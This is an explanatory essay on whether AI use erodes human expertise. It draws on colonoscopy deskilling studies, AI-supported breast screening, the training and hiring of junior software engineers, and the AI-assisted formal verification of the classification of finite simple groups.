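To find out whether AI erodes a skill, researchers have to compare how well the same people work without it before and after they start using it. Colonoscopy studies have come closest to this test, because some clinics turned an AI system on for some examinations and off for others. In breast screening, a large Swedish trial used AI to replace much of radiologists' reading, but it didn't test how well they read without it. The colonoscopy studies can show whether individual doctors lose skill and, to some extent, whether trainees learn less. None of these studies collected the numbers needed to tell whether a whole profession is approaching its critical population.

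### Unaided colonoscopies in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of how well a doctor searches is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems analyse the video during the examination and mark anything that looks like a polyp, but the doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove.

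Four Polish centres introduced one of these systems in late 2021 for a trial that automatically switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

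Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), whereas the earlier rate would have given about 184. The margin of error for this fall of 6 percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

The doctors seem to have missed mainly the less dangerous growths. They found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination both before and after AI was introduced, and they found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate change.

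### Other explanations for the fall

The study had no comparison group of doctors who worked through the same months without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme for bowel cancer, and the centres used the free capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The study includes 795 examinations from the first period and 1,382 from the second, counting those done with and without AI.

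The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and in 15% of younger ones. Budzyń and colleagues allowed for age, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients were examined. The doctors may also have hurried because they had so many more patients to see, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

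The results from the days with AI are hard to interpret for the same reason. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier, though the difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier trials exaggerated the benefits of AI because doctors in the comparison groups had lost some of their skill. But if the new patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen both with and without AI.

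The fall was also very uneven. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop small enough to be chance. The five women account for about two-thirds of the decline. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest before AI. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good spell to be followed by a more ordinary one. It is hard to see why AI would erode these five doctors' skill so much more than their colleagues'.

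Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. Lapses in attention can harm patients as much as lost skill can, but a doctor who has stopped looking carefully can start again, and can still teach others.

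In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may also move their effort to other parts of the job, such as checking the bowel's blind spots. In their reply, Budzyń and two of his coauthors describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses and say that better studies must determine "whether this effect is genuine".

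### Studies in Norway and Japan

A trial in Norway found no such fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so the Norwegian percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

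| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (on AI-free days) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after giving up AI) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after giving up AI) |

In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by an estimated 31%. The margin of error for the experienced Norwegian doctors ranges from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Norwegian results are therefore evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate, but not against a smaller one.

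Both results could be right. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the Polish study, point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The effect may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. Also, if the Polish doctors mainly missed tiny adenomas, a count limited to polyps of 5 mm or more might not have picked up the change.

Evidence from Japan makes the first explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital that had AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms for three years. Its doctors alternated between working with and without AI, much as the Polish doctors did but for far longer, and their unaided detection rate didn't decline. But the doctors may also have improved through experience over those three years, which could have hidden a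 loss of skill.

Together, these studies make a large, lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors unlikely, at least within a few years. Longer reliance on AI could do more damage. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila studied accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they had to work without it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Colonoscopy skills may hold up better, because doctors who use AI still do the whole examination themselves.

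### Doctors in training

Never-skilling could be a greater danger than deskilling, because a beginner has no old skill to fall back on. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026) combined the results of randomised trials and found that AI helps inexperienced doctors while they are using it. But a trainee who finds more adenomas with AI may or may not be learning to find them without it.

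In the Norwegian trial, most of the gain that the less experienced doctors seemed to keep after giving up AI comes from a change in who did the examinations. The group started at 31.9% and finished at 36.3%, but three of the seven doctors did only 56 colonoscopies between them in the last stage. The other four hardly changed, starting at 37.5% and ending at 38.8%.

That result could be reassuring or worrying. The first and last stages were about 17 months apart on average, and doctors at this point in their careers might be expected to improve in that time. AI may have held them back, or they may already have been about as good as they would get. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies. Only a comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI could show which explanation is right.

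*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI to doctors who had trained without it, and reported that those who trained with AI went on to do better colonoscopies. But the study included only six doctors, so one or two talented people could account for the difference.

The gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov fear the opposite. In another letter about the Polish study, they warn that trainees may learn to look for the marks on the screen instead of polyps, and so could miss growths that the AI doesn't mark. If they are right, the damage might not show up in an overall detection rate, because trainees could do well on the common growths and badly on the difficult ones. The evidence so far doesn't show that AI makes trainees worse, but it comes from few doctors,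 and the Norwegian ones had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began.

### What patients gain

If AI did little for patients, hospitals could use it less to protect doctors' skills. Its benefit in colonoscopy is uncertain. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that AI raised detection rates at every level of skill in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. A randomised trial in German private practices found no measurable advantage for experienced doctors, according to heise online's *Colonoscopy study*. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, reports that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

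Some of the additional adenomas may not matter much. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in the Japanese study found invasive cancer about twice as often without AI as with it. They suggest that the AI's marks draw attention to trivial growths. Okumura answers in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for AI to make much difference. Okumura thinks differences between the two groups of patients are a more likely explanation.

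The case for AI is stronger in breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, or breast X-ray. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard method or to one that used AI. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who didn't have cancer.

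*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives the counts behind the percentages. For every 1,000 women, screening found 6.4 cancers with AI and 5.0 without it. Over the next two years, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. So AI led to 1.4 more cancers found at screening but only 0.2 fewer afterward, and the second difference could be chance. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found after those two years, and others might never have caused trouble. Sánchez points out that the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Even so, the women in the AI group did at least as well on every measure in the final report, and a hospital would need a good reason not to offer patients AI-supported screening.

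### Fewer mammograms to read

Radiologists in the AI group also had much less to read. The system marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two read it. In an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, the AI group had 44% fewer readings, and the figure for the whole trial was almost the same. That is about 1,120 readings per 1,000 women instead of 2,000, with roughly 880 women having one reader and 120 having two.

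If a team of ten radiologists screens 50,000 women a year and two of them read each mammogram, each radiologist reads 10,000 a year. With AI, each reads 5,600, although the team is the same size and its patients are better off. Alternatively, six radiologists could do all the work, each reading about as many mammograms as before.

Radiologists may lose less practice than the drop in readings suggests, because most of the readings they no longer do are of healthy women. At the trial's detection rates, each of the ten radiologists used to see about 50 of the cancers that screening found each year. If the system sends nearly all the cancers to two readers, as it should, each radiologist would now see up to 64. A radiologist may learn more from these cancers than from thousands of normal images.

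But the system marks suspicious areas for the radiologist, who no longer has to find them unaided. If a region adopted the whole arrangement, hardly anyone there might read mammograms without help, even though total readings had fallen by less than half. Most mammograms would also have only one human reader, so radiologists would have fewer chances to discuss disagreements and learn what the other saw.

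Hospitals could further reduce how much radiologists read. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI and one radiologist found at least as many cancers as two radiologists. AI alone found 98% as many. If a screening programme relied on AI alone, its radiologists would stop reading mammograms.

The trial didn't test how well radiologists read without AI afterwards, so the effect on their unaided skill in breast screening is still unknown. The best evidence about unaided skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI takes over little of the work. The Polish results can't be used to predict the effect in breast screening, because looking for polyps alongside AI is quite different from no longer reading half of the images.

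### Whether either profession is shrinking

Breast radiologists are already in short supply, according to *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Lund University's account of the Swedish trial. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) notes that the shortage makes it hard for several countries to keep using two readers. Screening programmes in general lack radiologists, according to the German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), and radiologists' workload is likely to grow as guidelines extend screening to younger and older women.

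Neither the colonoscopy studies nor the Swedish trial tracked how many doctors entered or left their specialty, so they offer no evidence that AI has reduced the number of endoscopists or radiologists. The shortage isn't evidence of this either, because it was one of the reasons for using AI, and a shortage can occur while the number of doctors is rising if demand rises faster. Testing for such an effect would take yearly counts of trainees and qualified doctors, preferably from regions that adopted AI at different times.

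Where posts are already hard to fill, hospitals may use the time AI saves to clear waiting lists before they cut any jobs. The risk to the profession comes later, if hospitals decide they need fewer trainees. Even then, a 44% cut in the number of breast radiologists would lower the difficulty of the hardest skill they could sustain by only about 0.6 on Henrich's scale, compared with 2.3 for a 90% cut. The smaller cut would matter only for skills already near the limit. A headcount would also include any radiologists who could no longer read mammograms without AI.

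Some doctors think the profession can safely let certain skills go. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports that Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, used to worry that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it. The comparison is encouraging, but those surgeons had replaced one human skill with another that they practised every week. The newer methods also can't handle every complication, so some patients still need a surgeon who can do the older operation.

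## Software engineering and the training of beginners

Software engineers can hand AI the whole job, and at some companies they usually do, whereas doctors who use AI in a colonoscopy still steer the camera themselves. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market launch that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (Montoro, 2026, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*). In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products, up from less than 10% in early 2025 (iMasters, 2026, *Anthropic admite*).

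These shares don't show how much programming the engineers still do. Anthropic doesn't define a contribution or say how much of Claude's code people rework. It says each engineer now contributes more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, so even if engineers wrote only 3% of that by hand, they would be writing more than their entire daily output in 2024. But Anthropic also says its engineers increasingly "direct and review" Claude's work instead of writing line by line, so they probably do get less practice. Most of them could already program before AI could do it for them, whereas beginners have to learn when it already can.

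### What people learn when AI can write the code

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran an experiment with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a Python program do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, a timer that kept printing the seconds while other functions ran and a program that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant that could write the complete answer.

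Everyone then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and understanding the ideas behind Trio. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, about 15% of the total, although Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%. The AI group also wasn't reliably faster at the earlier task, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI.

The gap was widest on finding bugs. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the task and had to work out what had gone wrong, while the typical AI user ran into one. What people learned also varied greatly with how they used the assistant:

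| How people used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked for code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

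The 12 people in the last three rows, who used AI to understand Trio, averaged about 69%. Judging by these scores and the overall gap, the group without AI averaged roughly 66%, so the 12 seem to have learned about as much as that group did. But they chose to use AI that way, and may already have been keener to learn.

A school experiment avoids that problem because the researchers chose how the AI behaved. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes how Bastani and colleagues gave some high school students ordinary ChatGPT for mathematics practice. Their practice grades rose by 48%, but their grades in exams without AI fell by 17%. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades, without lowering exam grades.

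Some experiments have found that AI helps people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation on a later test taken without it. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain came mainly from people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they had to work without it.

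Shen and Tamkin's result is therefore better evidence about delegation than about AI in general. It also covers only one hour of work. The participants earned a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as they could, so they had little reason to study the library. More than half had programmed for at least seven years, so most were experienced programmers who were new to Trio. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model much weaker than today's coding agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because people can use them with even less thought.

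Yao also describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, which comes closer to professional training. When the lawyers later worked without AI, the juniors who had used it did no better on average than those who hadn't, but more of them did either very well or very badly. In Henrich's model, a wider spread around the same average lowers the critical population, but only if trainees can tell whom to copy.

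### Contest programmers over several years

Yao's own study covers much longer periods. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Programmers use the site to practise on puzzles and compete for a chess-style rating. The site doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao infers it from how people practise. Someone who pastes in AI's answers should solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem, and make fewer quick corrections after a failure.

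Among 5,283 active users, those who practised in this way improved more slowly. Users whose habit was one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain of 300 points. The link was about six times as strong among people who started competing after mid-2021, when the first widely used coding assistant appeared, as among those who started before 2019.

However, these ratings don't measure unaided skill, because Codeforces had no rule against AI in its contests until September 2024 and still can't enforce one. For a test without AI, Yao used the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where university teams of three compete under supervision. The result there points slightly the other way, with finalists who had started after mid-2021 doing a little better if their practice had moved further towards the AI pattern. Each additional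 standard deviation of shift went with about 0.16 more problems solved than it did among finalists from before AI (the average was 4.8). This estimate is based on only 67 people from the newer group.

Yao's explanation is that the contest's qualifying rounds eliminate people who have AI solve problems for them, leaving those who use it to practise. That fits the experiments, but finalists also have coaches and teammates, who may keep them from relying on AI too much. The measure of AI use is also doubtful, because people's habits didn't change abruptly when new AI tools came out, and the newer users differed most from the older ones on fairly hard problems, where AI was less likely to supply a correct answer.

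The study shows that people can still become excellent programmers after starting with AI available, but it can't show whether fewer do, because ratings only compare users with one another. If everyone's skill fell by the same amount, the ratings wouldn't change.

Supervised tests like the contest finals could detect such a fall if their difficulty stayed the same from year to year. The tests need supervision because asking people not to use AI isn't enough. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in another about a quarter did so despite an explicit warning.

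### Fewer first jobs

Beginners also need jobs in which to learn. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) provides the best-known figures on this, using payroll records covering millions of US workers. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, examines employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations where AI can do most of the work. By June 2026, it was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of people the same age in other occupations. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

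Since November 2022, employment of young people has fallen by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the others, so growth in the other occupations accounts for about half of the gap. The fall came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving.

The 19% covers all the exposed occupations, and the update gives no separate figure for software. The gap remains when computer occupations are left out, so it isn't just a slump in technology jobs, but that also makes it weak evidence about software in particular. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, call the fall among young software developers "precipitous" and say it has several causes.

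In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet blame rising interest rates for the fall in jobs for young workers. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but anyone can check the dates they rely on. Job advertisements in the occupations exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the US central bank began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT came out. Almost half of the fall in jobs for young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, when few companies could have reorganised their work around AI. Advertisements for senior posts fell about as much as those for junior ones.

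They also point out that a general hiring freeze can look like a cut aimed at the young. If an occupation hires nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 loses a quarter of its members to ageing and gains none, while each older group gains members from the next younger one. This weakens the case that AI is replacing juniors in particular. But a hiring freeze still stops a profession from training new people, whatever the reason for it.

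Others blame earlier over-hiring. The Stanford Review, a student publication, notes that Meta grew from about 45,000 employees to more than 86,000 in three years while borrowing was cheap, and Alphabet from 119,000 to more than 190,000. Companies that had hired so many people would have needed fewer beginners even without AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede part of this. When they allow for each firm's overall growth or decline, the gap becomes significant only in 2024, so other causes probably explain at least some of the earlier fall. But they find that exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Over-hiring doesn't explain all of it either, because young workers in these occupations had already lost their pandemic gains, relative to other young workers, by November 2022.

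AI therefore probably explains some of the recent gap, though nobody can say how much. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, part of it began before generative AI, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. The cause affects how long the shortage of first jobs will last. A slump caused by high interest rates should end when rates fall, but if AI does the work beginners used to do, those jobs may not come back.

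### How slowly a profession would shrink

The following numbers illustrate the effect of a lasting cut in new engineers and are not a forecast. Suppose a country has 100,000 software engineers who each work for 30 years, so about 3,300 retire and 3,300 start every year. Then the number starting falls by 80%, to about 670 a year, and stays there. The last column shows a specialism, such as maintaining one kind of old banking system, that starts with 40 people and shrinks at the same rate.

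| Years after the cut | All engineers | Less than 10 years' experience | At least 20 years' experience | Small specialism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 33,300 | 33,300 | 40 |
| 10 | 73,300 | 6,700 | 33,300 | 29 |
| 20 | 46,700 | 6,700 | 33,300 | 19 |
| 30 | 20,000 | 6,700 | 6,700 | 8 |

In the first year the profession shrinks by less than 3%. The number of veterans doesn't change for 20 years, because everyone who becomes one in that time started before the cut. Average experience rises from 15 years to almost 21, so the profession would look more expert than before. Over the next ten years it loses four-fifths of its veterans, and training replacements with as much experience would then take another 20 years.

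Even after 30 years, 20,000 engineers remain. If they are all in contact with one another, the difficulty of the hardest skill they could sustain falls by only 1.6 on Henrich's scale, to about 10.5. That is above the values of 6 to 9 used earlier for hard skills, so the profession as a whole would be in little danger of losing its ordinary skills for lack of people.

The specialism is much more vulnerable. Somebody joined it about every nine months before the cut, but only about every four years afterwards. If people join at random, there is a 7% chance that nobody will join in a given decade. A specialism that started with ten people would have an average of two left after 30 years, and about a one in seven chance of having none. Specialists don't depend only on one another, because they can learn a lot from engineers in neighbouring fields. But a count of all software engineers would not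 show that the last person who understood a particular system was about to retire.

An 80% cut is far larger than anything in the payroll data. If the whole 19% gap became a permanent cut in the number of people starting, 81,000 engineers would remain after 30 years. But never-skilling wouldn't show up in payroll data. If companies hired as many beginners as before and only one in five learned to work unaided, the number of practitioners would fall as the table shows, with no change in the number of jobs. The two effects also multiply, so if 19% fewer beginners started and only half of them learned to work unaided, about 40,000 practitioners would remain.

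### Why a firm may leave the training to others

Every software company will need experienced engineers in 20 years, but each can hope that other companies will train them. Suppose a firm spends $200,000 in salary and colleagues' time to train a beginner, who then brings whoever employs them $300,000 more than their pay. If half of all trainees leave right after training, the firm gets back $150,000 per trainee on average, so it loses $50,000 on each one, although the industry as a whole gains $100,000. A firm does better by hiring people its competitors have trained, but if every firm does that, they will run out of trained people to hire.

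Firms faced this problem before AI and trained beginners anyway, partly because beginners did useful work while they learned. If their simple tasks were worth $100,000 in this example, the net cost of training would be $100,000 and the firm would still profit. Once AI does those tasks for almost nothing, the firm loses money by training beginners, so it can make sense to stop even if experienced engineers are as valuable as ever.

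In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, Rohde (2026) calls the result "capability debt". Firms maintain their output while the skills and apprenticeships behind it decline, and they may not notice until something breaks. Rohde synthesizes existing research and doesn't measure the debt. But the cohort example shows why the debt could grow unnoticed, since a firm saves the salaries immediately and the supply of veterans doesn't fall for 20 years.

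The market would correct some of this. As experienced engineers became scarce, their pay would rise, and more beginners would accept low wages or fund their own training to gain that experience. Firms could also ask trainees to stay for a fixed period or repay part of the cost of their training. A firm with unusual systems has a stronger reason to train its own people, because much of what they learn is useless to a competitor. These remedies work best if people act before the shortage, since engineers need years to gain experience, however high the pay.

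Firms may also be right not to train beginners. If they expect AI to do the work of experienced engineers within a few years, training a beginner could waste the beginner's time as well as the firm's money. A firm that is wrong about this can hire engineers trained by other firms, but if all firms stop training and AI falls short, there will be too few experienced engineers.

### From writing code to judging it

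Perhaps engineers are losing a skill they no longer need. On this view, their job is increasingly to decide what a program should do and judge whether it does it, and AI can write the code. Most programmers similarly stopped writing the basic instructions that a processor carries out once other programs could produce them, and the profession then grew enormously. Only a few specialists still need to know how to write them.

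Shen and Tamkin's experiment partly supports the idea that beginners could learn to judge code without writing much of it. People who typed out the AI's code by hand did no better on the quiz than people who pasted it in, so they don't seem to have learned from writing the code. The two people with the highest average score had AI write the code first and then asked about it. These results may not hold for larger groups or harder work.

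But Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz to reduce the effect of small syntax errors on the scores. The quiz tested the skills people need to judge AI's work, and the AI group still did worse, especially at finding bugs. So training engineers remains a problem even if their work changes. Beginners would need practice at judging code, and a company that gives them finished work to approve may not provide it.

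The payroll data show that employment has fallen among young people in occupations that depend mainly on book knowledge and risen among experienced people in occupations that depend more on tacit knowledge. Employers seem to want the judgment that comes with experience, but they are hiring fewer of the people who would have to acquire it.

Nobody yet knows whether someone can become a good judge of code without years of writing it, because almost all of today's experienced engineers learned by writing it. To find out, companies could regularly give the same faulty programs to engineers who started before AI and engineers who started with it, and have both groups check them without help. They would have to do this while they still employ enough engineers trained before AI to teach the others if the results are bad.

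## The classification of finite simple groups

A computer program can test a written proof step by step, which gives mathematicians a way to check AI's work that software engineers mostly lack. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math used AI to put what is probably the longest proof in mathematics into a form that such a program could check. In 2015, perhaps four people understood that proof, and the youngest was 66. Mathematicians no longer need those people to confirm the theorem, but may still need them to explain how and why the proof works.

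### The theorem and why its proof is so long

A group is a collection of moves that you can combine and undo. For example, a cube has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same. Doing one after another always amounts to one of the 24, and each has a reverse, so they form a group. Finite groups break down into "simple" groups, which break down no further, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification theorem lists every finite simple group. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the list has 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. The largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

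The hard part was proving that the list is complete. According to Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics*, more than 100 mathematicians wrote the proof, which takes up 10,000 to 15,000 journal pages in some 500 articles, most of them written between 1950 and the early 1980s. The overall strategy is to suppose that some finite simple group is not on the list, take the smallest such group, and show that it can't exist. That meant working through a huge number of cases. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein set out a plan for dividing them up, and he then kept track of who was doing what.

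The articles never contained everything these mathematicians knew. Steingart (2012), in *A Group Theory of Group Theory*, found that their techniques spread mostly through teaching and conversation, and that the printed proofs were shorthand for arguments they had already settled in person. The mathematicians also tolerated small errors that didn't threaten the main result. This works as long as readers can fill in the missing steps and correct the errors. By the 1980s, Steingart writes, the proof faced "uninvention", which MacKenzie and Spinardi thought could happen to nuclear weapons. The articles would still be in libraries, but only a shrinking group would know how to find them and fit them together.

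### A gap in the proof

Gorenstein declared the proof finished in 1981, but it still lacked one of its last steps, the quasithin case, which covers groups that are small in a certain technical sense. According to Michael Aschbacher's *Quasithin Groups*, Geoff Mason had announced a solution in about 1980 but never published it. A few people received Mason's long manuscript slowly, section by section, and took years to realise that it was incomplete. Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004. Their repair ran to 1,221 pages, according to the Chinese news report *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (虎嗅网, 2026).

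For more than twenty years, mathematicians relied on a theorem that nobody had completely proved. They were able to repair the proof partly because they noticed the gap while contributors to the original could still work on it. Aschbacher, one of the main contributors, was only about 60 when the repair appeared. If nobody had noticed the gap until the 2040s, somebody would have had to write the missing part without help from anyone who had worked on the rest.

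### Four ageing specialists

Gorenstein worried that the proof would be lost in dusty libraries. In 1982 he and Richard Lyons persuaded Ronald Solomon to help them write a "second-generation" proof, which would set out the whole argument in one place and far fewer pages. The first volume appeared in 1994, two years after Gorenstein's death. By 2015, six of a planned ten or eleven volumes had appeared. Two more followed in 2018, and pqnelson's list of the volumes includes a ninth.

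In 2015 Scientific American reported that Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon, then aged between 66 and 71, might be the only people alive who understood the proof. Solomon doubted that anyone had read all of it, and Smith said, "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget." The estimate of four experts is a journalist's impression rather than a count, and nobody else seems to have published one.

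Many other mathematicians knew parts of the proof, so the effective population for its techniques was larger than four. But these four were nearly the same age, so the knowledge of how the parts fit together was about as vulnerable as a kayak design known only to five old men. In 2011 they had published a 350-page outline of the proof, prompted by another mathematician's remark that no single person would be able to understand it.

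Younger mathematicians were hard to recruit because they saw the theorem as already done. The number of specialists therefore fell because they had succeeded, long before AI could help with this work. Production of Fogbank had also stopped because the work was finished. Money was probably a smaller obstacle. One contributor guessed in 1982 that all the conferences and special programmes behind the proof had cost perhaps a few million dollars.

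Inna Capdeboscq, who was 44 in 2015, was one of the few younger people to join. She had taken a class from Solomon, who later asked her to help work out missing pieces of the sixth volume, and she got hooked. The unfinished work gave her a reason to learn the old methods and Solomon a reason to teach them.

### Twenty-four days

Putting even a small part of the classification into a form that a computer can check used to take years. One early milestone is Walter Feit and John Thompson's 1963 theorem that every finite simple group outside the cyclic family has an even number of elements. Fifteen people spent six years putting its proof into that form, according to *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026). The same article describes a team led from Tsinghua University that used AI to do the same for that theorem and three others in about seven months. In early September 2026, a member of the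 team said that the full classification was still very far off.

Axiom released the formal proof less than eight weeks later. Its engineers and mathematicians had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, dividing the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the agents drew on 715 papers and books and wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

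Axiom's proof is 43.1 million lines long. Lean's main library, which people built over nine years, has 2.3 million, according to a maintainer quoted on the link blog skybrian. Someone who read one line of the proof per second, eight hours a day, would need about four years to finish.

| Version of the proof | Length | Time taken | What a newcomer needs in order to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000–15,000 pages | About 1950 to 2004 | Hundreds of articles and a specialist's guidance |
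| Second-generation | 10 or 11 volumes planned | Since 1982 | The volumes and the results they cite |
| Lean | 43.1 million lines | 24 days, starting from the original | A computer, and enough training to read the definitions |

The work also exposed errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and unstated conditions, which an expert corrects almost without noticing. But Axiom also lists 34 departures from the published record that were more noteworthy. The most serious concerned a result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In a 1986 proof, the mathematician Walter claimed that a certain class of groups was closed, meaning that a particular operation on its members never leads outside the class. The claim fails for a group called PSL₂(49), which has only 58,800 elements, yet the error stood in the classification proof for about forty years.

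The theorem survived. 虎嗅网 reports that Axiom filled the hole by proving a new result with Lyons and Solomon, using a theory Solomon had developed in 1976. Lyons and Solomon were two of the four specialists from 2015 and were by then in their late seventies or early eighties. AI systems had solved major open problems by that autumn, so the agents might have found a repair without the two men. It's also unclear who saw that Solomon's theory would help. Still, Axiom could question people who had helped build the original proof, and a company that tried the same thing in 2046 probably couldn't count on that.

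### What a proof checker guarantees

Unlike the Fogbank records, a proof in Lean has to spell out every step. A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. The result doesn't depend on the author's reputation, how plausible the proof seems, or whether a person or an AI wrote it. If a published lemma holds only for groups with an odd number of elements and the author forgot to say so, the Lean proof fails until someone adds the condition.

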